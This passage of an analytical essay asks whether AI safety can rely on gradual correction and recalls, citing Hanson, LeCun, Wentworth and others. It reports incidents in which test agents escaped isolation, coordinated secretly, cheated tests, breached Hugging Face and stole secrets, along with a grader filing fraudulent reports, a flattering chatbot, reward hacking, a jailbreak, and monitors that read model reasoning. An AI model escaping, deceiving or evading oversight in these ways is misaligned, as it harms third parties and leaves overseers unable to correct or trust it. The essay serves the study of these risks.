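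This future would still be fast by ordinary standards. Hanson thought that an economy run by AI might double every month. He expected methods of control to speed up too, partly because software would need ways to control other software, and people could copy them. In a 2023 post he predicted that the transition to such an economy would take about ten years, which he considered plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems whose aims differed from their owners'.

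But if the economy doubles every month, it grows about 17 million times larger (2^24) in the two years a human court spends on a case. People would have to rely on software to do most of the correcting, and Hanson acknowledged that people who don't speed up with the world face greater risks unless they have allies who do. His argument is therefore less reassuring than the usual picture of engineers and regulators working through a recall.

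Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that developers could manage catastrophic risks through gradual improvement. In the 2023 TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he rejected the idea that a slightly faulty superintelligence would take over the world as soon as someone turned it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, filling it with a thousand people and sending it across the ocean without a test flight. He said that nobody would be so stupid, and that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

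A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as saying that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, and that small errors may hurt some people. He also told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had no doubt machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain. According to The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun*, he expects this to happen in several phases, starting with systems that learn how the world works by observing it, as baby animals do. If he is right, engineers will be able to study each kind of system before they build the next.

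Engineers can test a new aircraft without passengers, so a crash during a test flight kills only the crew. These tests are useful because the aircraft behaves the same way when it carries passengers. But an AI could behave well while it has little power, pass every early test, and then behave badly once it has a lot. LeCun would address this by building in objectives that the system has to satisfy during any task, and he thinks writing them would be somewhat like writing laws. But legislators usually have to amend laws after people find loopholes, so the objectives might need trial and error too.

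In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. A new method may appear suddenly, but they think nearly all the benefits and risks come from its use, which spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they collected about fifty applications that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

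Tests can miss serious faults, which is one reason for caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in effect it had been getting credit for predicting sepsis that doctors already suspected.

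Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and adjustment, but took more than twenty years because companies could put more cars on the road only after the previous round had gone safely enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to catch AI systems that take orders too literally. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned, not give it control of a factory.

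Adoption is sometimes fast. LeCun recalls that neural networks for speech recognition were in phones within eighteen months of the first successful papers. Carmakers were using neural networks for automatic emergency braking within a few years of a similar advance in image recognition. Europe later made such braking compulsory, and LeCun credits the braking with a 40% fall in frontal collisions. Emergency braking is safety-critical, but it takes over only for a moment and leaves the driver in charge the rest of the time.

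A more serious limitation is that slow adoption reduces only the harms that come from adoption. An AI system that escaped from its developer's computers and copied itself elsewhere could do damage before any hospital or airline had bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility but consider catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions) much more speculative than the other risks. They would rely mainly on general defences such as better cybersecurity. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

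### What correction depends on

The 737 MAX met nearly all the conditions that make a product correctable. An AI product might not.

| Condition | The 737 MAX | How an AI product could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the harm | Two aircraft crashed | It makes millions of decisions slightly worse |
| Investigators can trace the harm to the product | Flight recorders pointed to the software | Several AI systems and many human choices contribute |
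| The harm is limited and survivable | 346 people died | One failure disables power grids across a continent |
| Someone can withdraw the product | Regulators grounded nearly 400 aircraft | Thousands of people hold their own copies |
| Lessons apply to the next version | The repair went into the same design | The next model has abilities the last one lacked |
| Correction is faster than the release of dangerous new versions | The design stayed the same for two years | A new model appears every four months |

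Slow development helps most with the last of these, by lengthening the time between versions. It may help with some of the others, but it doesn't guarantee any of them.

Social media shows that correction can be slow even when there is plenty of time. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with transport, where a crash is usually easy to blame on a faulty vehicle and immediately damages the maker's reputation. Social media companies use a kind of AI to choose what people see. People blame these algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they cause. Even in transport, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's job in the early decades of the car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early.

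Hanson's claim that losses fall mainly on participants also has many exceptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have killed pedestrians as well as drivers. When a court uses biased software to assess people awaiting trial, the accused suffer rather than the court that bought it. In one of Hanson's own examples, citizens who let an AI tell the police whom to jail may end up in jail, but the person jailed may have opposed the system from the start. People who choose a product have less reason to correct its faults when those faults hurt somebody else.

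Failures can also spread further as the world becomes more connected. Hanson considers this a modest reason for people to worry more about problems elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys a catastrophic amount of data. They write that it would be little comfort that the company behind the agent would eventually go out of business. They want to prevent any company from becoming so dominant.

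Withdrawing a product is harder once people have organized their work around it. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, but a hospital that had replaced staff with an AI system might have no one to do the work if the system were withdrawn. Hanson recognizes that designs become entrenched but argues that people can still change them at great expense if control matters enough. That is probably true when money is the only obstacle. If patients would die during the changeover, a hospital might reasonably keep using a system it knows is faulty.

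### Faults that people don't see

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, challenges the hope that trial and error will make AI safe. Wentworth agrees that trial and error works well in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for AI, people will probably survive, so anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

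This is advice about where to direct effort, and it doesn't show that those cases are likely. The division is also less sharp than Wentworth suggests. Engineers often get some useful feedback on a problem but not enough, and a researcher who invents a way to detect a hidden fault lets engineers correct it by trial and error.

Wentworth lists a fast takeoff and deliberate deception by AI as two well-known ways for trial and error to fail, but he is more interested in ordinary failures that require neither. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his screen, so they stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, and probably more over time because the executive can no longer see what needs repair.

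He thinks a standard way of training AI has the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. This removes many of the mistakes that raters notice. But if they regularly overlook some kind of mistake, the training can favour it, and the model's remaining faults become harder to see.

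Wentworth considers the objection that organizations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that people couldn't easily have wiped out humanity with twentieth-century technology. The 737 MAX fits both points. Boeing had left the software that caused the crashes out of the pilots' manual, and the fault still came to light, but only by killing people. A more powerful product with a hidden fault could kill many more before anyone found it.

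Sometimes nobody hides a danger, but people miss it because they fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before somebody discovers how easily it can be turned into a bomb. Testing whether it produces electricity would not have revealed this.

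An AI could point out the dangers, but people would need some way to judge its advice. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung and then mix the product with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and to test it himself he would have to follow instructions for making explosives from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

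Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a harm that builds up slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people's brains became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. The real history is worse for the gradualist in one way, because sales went ahead even after workers making the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924 and scientists soon warned about the danger to the public. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. More time would not have helped much, because governments needed to act on weak early evidence and failed to do so for half a century.

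Wentworth also quotes Christiano on goals that people can't easily measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Likewise, police can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects AI to become very good at achieving whatever people measure. For a while, people would notice the bad results and improve their measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Christiano is the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, so he is warning about what could happen at roughly the pace gradualists hope for.

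*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from October 2025, is slightly more hopeful about trial and error. It considers a fairly powerful AI that is mostly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, in situations similar to its training, and explores whether developers could improve it step by step until it is corrigible in all situations. Its author leaves the possibility open, but thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

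Narayanan and Kapoor are far more confident. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to catch it lying. The medieval lord had neither advantage. These methods may be enough while people can still check the inspecting systems' reports, but they weaken as the reports get harder to understand.

### When markets and courts are too slow

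Even a visible fault gets repaired only if somebody has a reason to repair it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list the usual reasons: customers avoid unsafe products, courts make companies pay for damage, and regulators impose rules. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't abandon safety to do it, most plausibly because these pressures already make them bear much of the cost of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competition damaged safety in steamboats, mining and meatpacking until regulators made companies pay for their carelessness.

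Askell and colleagues doubt that the same pressures are strong enough for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complicated model, just as airline passengers can't judge flight software. Customers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but waiting exposes everyone to those accidents, some of which may be irreversible. Askell and colleagues expect this danger to grow as people use more capable systems for more purposes.

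Courts have another problem with very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Askell and colleagues make this assumption to study a bad case, and don't believe it is true of real companies.

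They argue that markets and liability may do very little to make AI safer if progress is discontinuous. A company that suddenly got ten years ahead of its rivals in cyberattack and defence could undermine them or seize resources, so its success would no longer depend on satisfying customers. A court could hold it liable only if the accident was not catastrophic, the law had kept up with the technology, and somebody could enforce the judgment. Precautions taken before release, such as industry standards or international oversight, would then be more useful than penalties afterwards.

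Askell and colleagues call the case for a sudden end to the race speculative, and Hanson thinks such a leap very unlikely. But showing that progress is smooth wouldn't refute their argument, because they add that continuous progress could have a similar effect if it were fast enough. Regulators and courts would still act too late. Companies would also have less reason to keep safety agreements, since rivals might have no later chance to punish them for cheating.

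Slow institutions can sometimes install safeguards that act fast. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new curbs that regulators introduced afterwards, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Regulators took much longer to respond than the crash lasted, but the curbs work quickly enough to interrupt the next crash. Regulators could design them because the first crash was survivable and left a clear record.

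### Making companies pay for near misses

Hanson has proposed making companies pay heavily for smaller AI accidents to help prevent a catastrophe. In *Foom Liability*, he observes that a local intelligence explosion ending in human extinction would require many unusual things to happen together. An AI would have to improve itself enormously, change its values, hide this from its owners and overcome all resistance. He thinks there would probably be many near misses for every such disaster. An AI might get caught trying to deceive its owners, or escape but be unable to do much damage. If companies were liable for these accidents, they would take precautions that also made extinction less likely.

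He would make companies liable even when they had been careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. Hanson would then increase the damages according to how closely the accident resembled the catastrophe:

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here *D* is the amount the company owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

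- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. A company whose AI does $10 million of damage with none of these conditions owes $11 million. If three of them contributed, it owes $88 million, and if all eight did, it owes about $2.8 billion. The fixed sum matters when an alarming accident does little harm. If an AI stole $1,000 with five of the conditions met, its owner would owe about $32 million.

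Hanson would also require companies to carry insurance when the possible damages exceed their wealth. This partly answers the complaint that courts are slow, because a company would have to pay for its risks before any accident or trial. But insurers would need to know roughly how likely an accident was, and Askell and colleagues warn that even developers may struggle to estimate that. Insurers would also find it hard to cover the largest losses. For the imaginary company with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, full cover would cost at least $10 billion, and the insurer would need $1 trillion to pay the claim.

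The legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes a similar plan on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He would change the law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic.

Both plans depend on smaller accidents that can be punished, or at least on companies expecting them. An AI able to take over might also realize that it should wait until it was almost certain to succeed, and then there would be no failed attempt to take to court. Hanson's near misses are more likely if AI systems want to escape before they have that much patience and skill. Nobody knows which will come first, but the proposal in *Foom Liability* would cost little if the accidents never happened, and Hanson designed it to appeal to people who disagree about the risk.

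The rule also appealed to Yudkowsky, up to a point. He said he could imagine it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. That condition is hard to meet, because AI companies can move fairly easily and a country that wanted to attract them could decline to adopt the rule.

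## What happened when AI systems had to be withdrawn or stopped

Companies and governments have now withdrawn or stopped enough AI systems that the recall argument can be compared with what happened. The cases range from driverless taxis, which are close to the products the argument is about, to AI models that did damage before their release.

### Robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the type of collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

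The recall took about five weeks. Cruise had not properly told regulators about the dragging, and in November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later. Cruise never went back to carrying passengers without a driver, so nobody found out how well the repair would have worked.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has a longer record.

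| Recall | Fault | Cars | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck | 444 | Two taxis hit the same truck within minutes |
| June 2024 | Took too little care to avoid utility poles | 672 | A taxi hit a pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | Drove into chains and gates | 1,212 | Regulators investigated a series of minor crashes |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | about 3,000 | A video from Atlanta and reports from schools in Austin |

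These recalls are quick because Waymo sends new software to the whole fleet, and it has often finished before it files the paperwork. But the school bus repair didn't fully work. Waymo had updated its cars by mid-November 2025, and Austin's school district kept reporting violations afterwards. The district could do so because its buses carry cameras. Without them, Waymo might have believed for longer that it had solved the problem.

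On the whole, the robotaxi cases support the gradualist view. Each fault was narrow, few people were hurt, and the company could improve the same basic system each time.

### Two withdrawn chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people excessively. It praised foolish plans and encouraged some users' delusions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Users noticed the flattery almost at once and posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

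OpenAI later explained that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. Wentworth had warned about this kind of fault, which raters reward because they don't recognize it. The new version did well in the company's tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it.

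Withdrawing the update took days, but dealing with the wider problem took much longer. Several families have since sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, but users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within about a day.

Claude Fable 5 was almost the reverse case, since a government order led to its withdrawal before anyone had shown that it had done harm. The AI company Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as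 the first known American use of export controls in this way.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It argued that if governments withdrew every model with such a flaw, companies could hardly release new ones.

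In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after losing it. Anthropic also reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

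If that is right, the government interrupted a service with hundreds of millions of users over an ability that other products already offered. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this claim, but it named the models, so other people could test them. The suspension shows that a government can take a very popular model out of use within hours, but not that officials can tell which model to withdraw. The repair also addressed only one method, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks.

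According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI complied with a similar request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, but warned that this shouldn't become normal practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of actions by itself.) No customer was using the model mainly responsible for the break-in, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

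OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see everything they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents working on those 198 seldom gave up. They found ways out of their isolation, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and looked for answers on other companies' computers.

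METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the result. OpenAI says this effort was pointless, because its own scoring program didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past.

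OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- On 12 May, an agent left the first message for others.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.
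- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused part of OpenAI's system to fail. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board.
- On 8 July, the day the rebuilding finished, agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet.

The July repair lasted less than a day because it fixed the damage but not the behaviour that caused it. The people leading the response didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. A car company could make the same mistake, but an AI system, unlike a car, can look for another way to misbehave after a repair.

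The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access two days later. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to the police but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and realized the next day, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agents were the attackers. By then, about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw the unauthorized behaviour.

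The harm was serious for the companies but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets belonging to OpenAI. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

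OpenAI's explanation is partly reassuring. It already had a tool that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble, but it hadn't applied the tool to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the tool would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that putting the model in ChatGPT's normal setup could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. Both findings suggest that OpenAI was careless with precautions it already had, a problem a company can correct.

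Another problem is harder to fix. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating because the scoring program failed to detect it, and the cheating had become more common. Wentworth's worry about human raters therefore applies to scoring programs too.

### Pauses and further incidents

OpenAI responded by locking away the weights of the model responsible, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and it postponed its largest planned training run. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities advanced faster than safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that a pause was unnecessary for its own most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards.

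OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping faster. When its monitoring flags something serious, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. In a post on the new system, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. That is a large share, and a company in a close race would be tempted to cut it. The monitoring also relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) points out that other research has found such reasoning doesn't always reveal what a model is doing.

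A correction rule that works in half an hour would be far faster than any in the history of aviation. But the incidents continued. On 20 September, an agent got out of its permitted environment during a training run, and five days later OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most advanced models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. On 6 October, an AI system that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings.

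Gradualists can fairly count the shelved release as a success, because OpenAI found a fault and kept the product from its customers at a high cost. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller case, in which a few OpenAI employees tried a model made for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

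Other faults came to light much later. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models, starting with six incidents and reaching 19 by the middle of October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI learned of many of them only months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case from June, an agent got past the access controls on a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, on 26 June, an agent spent money from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

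The delays count against the recall argument, which assumes that somebody notices the harm. Nobody saw a crash, and the owners of the website and the wallet may not have known that anything had happened. But OpenAI probably found these cases by searching its old records with better tools, so the late discoveries also suggest that it was getting better at noticing them.

The number of known incidents is weak evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and some deception. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions during security tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and Meta have also reported escapes. If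 companies run ten times as many agents and look twice as hard, they could find twenty times as many incidents without any single agent becoming less safe. To measure the trend, they would have to publish how many agents they ran and how thoroughly they checked them.

Governments have begun trying to hold OpenAI responsible. A coalition of 15 states demanded information about the attack, and California sued on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times, that it had disclosed only 27 of those cases, and that the September pause lasted just five days. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and, according to Inc. Russia, says that all the large developers face the same risks.

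Hanson's proposed liability rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to prevent such incidents. At least three of his eight conditions seem to fit the July attack, because the system acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and took things belonging to others. Negligent monitoring is arguably a fourth. If all four count and the victims lost $5 million, the company would owe $96 million, using the same figures as before (a fixed sum of $1 million and a multiplier of 2).

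### Danger during building and testing

Three years before the attack, Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that regulators were planning to step in at the wrong stage. The paper describes a common kind of proposal in which a company builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This makes sense if the danger starts at release, as with a faulty brake line, which is no threat to the public until the car is on a public road.

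Korzekwa thinks the approach fails for advanced AI in two ways. One is that tests don't reliably show how a system will behave later. In one example he mentions, a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In another, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and removing the fast ones. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment and stop reproducing there.

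His other objection is that a capable AI can do harm while people are still building and testing it. It might find a weakness in the computers around it, or manipulate someone who works on it, and gain influence that nobody chose to give it. Deciding not to release it would then come too late to prevent the harm.

The July attack fits this second objection. OpenAI was running the tests to learn what safeguards its models needed before release, and the tests themselves caused the harm. LeCun's comparison with aircraft fails here because a test flight mainly endangers people who agreed to be on board, and Hugging Face had not agreed to the tests. The attack also complicates the hope that slow development will help by allowing more testing, since extra months of testing reduce the danger only if the company can contain what it tests.

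Korzekwa acknowledges that rules like those for products may be useful alongside others, especially early on, and he doesn't propose an alternative. Other technologies can also hurt outsiders before anyone sells them. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can start an outbreak without having a product, so governments regulate how the laboratory works. They could treat AI companies the same way, with rules about isolation, monitoring and who may stop a test. Korzekwa's argument is therefore much stronger against relying on recalls than against learning from mistakes.

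### Models that nobody can recall

Every successful withdrawal described so far depended on the company's control of the software, as when OpenAI and Anthropic switched off models on their own servers. But some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models themselves.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any one of them can be copied again. When Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted the weights on a public forum within about a week. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but other people had copies and the model remained easy to find.

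Repairs don't reach these copies either. Someone using a model to commit crimes doesn't want to install a safer version, whereas the owner of a recalled car usually wants the new brakes. Safeguards such as Anthropic's classifier run separately from the model, so a person with the weights can leave them out, and can also train the model a little further to undo its refusals. A 2026 column in Fast Company was titled *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*. A drug company can't collect every pill either, but each pill works only once, and the company can stop making more.

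Anthropic found that other models could identify the same software weaknesses as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. If that ability had been a real danger, the American government could have removed Fable 5 from use in an evening, but it could not have done anything about the copies of Kimi.

Theft would have the same effect as publication. OpenAI could lock away the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had the only copy, and it has since tightened control over who and what can access its weights. It expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

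Gradualists have a partial answer, which is that published weights don't improve by themselves, so a model that is dangerous in 2026 may be much less so in 2028, when defenders have better ones. Publishing weights also lets thousands of outsiders look for faults. This answer is persuasive for cyberattacks, where people can repair the weaknesses that an old model can find. It is less persuasive if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since its instructions would still work after hospitals had newer models. Slow development helps in either case if people use the time to find such abilities before anyone publishes the weights. After publication, more time can help people prepare for misuse, but it won't let them withdraw the model.

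### Were these survivable warnings?

A gradualist can reply that this record roughly matches what the recall argument predicts, since trial and error requires some errors. The company that the agents attacked caught them, nobody died, and the agents' maker published a detailed account. The maker then changed its rules and delayed its products, and it now has to answer to a court. Hanson expected many near misses before any catastrophe, and OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot".

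Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued earlier in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that AI companies should develop their safety practices by trial and error too. Thorough risk management took decades to mature in other industries, and he argued that AI companies can't wait that long. He wants them to adopt imperfect rules early, see what goes wrong and revise them often. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) OpenAI's 30-minute rule is an example. The company wrote it because the earlier arrangements had failed, and it will presumably have to change it again.

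This is a strong reply to the claim that people can't learn from AI's failures, but it doesn't establish that they will learn in time. People who expect a later catastrophe also expect smaller accidents first, so the accidents alone don't favour either side. The two sides differ about what comes next. If correction is working, companies should discover incidents sooner, and their repairs should hold in the next model. If it is failing, known incidents may become rarer because the systems have become better at avoiding notice.

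One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. It could be the last if later systems are more careful. The July agents were easy to study because they wrote out their reasoning, left messages where people could read them and caused a breakdown. A system that did none of this could do more damage while its makers learned much less from it.

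It is also uncertain whether the present repairs will hold, because nobody has finished finding the causes. METR has called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's fix works. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its team spent at OpenAI. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other groups examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, which will look for signs that models are hiding misbehaviour, may study only the models and training periods OpenAI approved in advance.

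## Could a human-level system improve itself rapidly?

People who expect a fast takeoff think a human-level system could take over the research that produces better AI. They think AI could then change too much during a full investigation of an AI incident, which can take weeks or months, for the findings to be useful. The findings would still come soon enough to be useful if the next few models resembled the one that went wrong.

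### The argument from Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But his argument leaves out how hard the next design would be. If each improvement made the next one ten times harder to find, the machines might keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Yudkowsky stressed that an AI could improve the mind that does the research. Scientists have better instruments and libraries than in 1600, but roughly the same brains. An AI that improved its own algorithms would bring a better mind to the next round. In 2013 he drew on computer chess, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an intelligence explosion that might last anywhere from seconds to years.

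A company can also copy a trained AI in minutes and run it faster on better hardware, whereas raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies at once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model.

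In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

Eth and Davidson point out that an early human-level system might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement would take five years. A company could therefore have a human-level system for some time before it could run one efficiently.

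Bostrom put the argument in a general form:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

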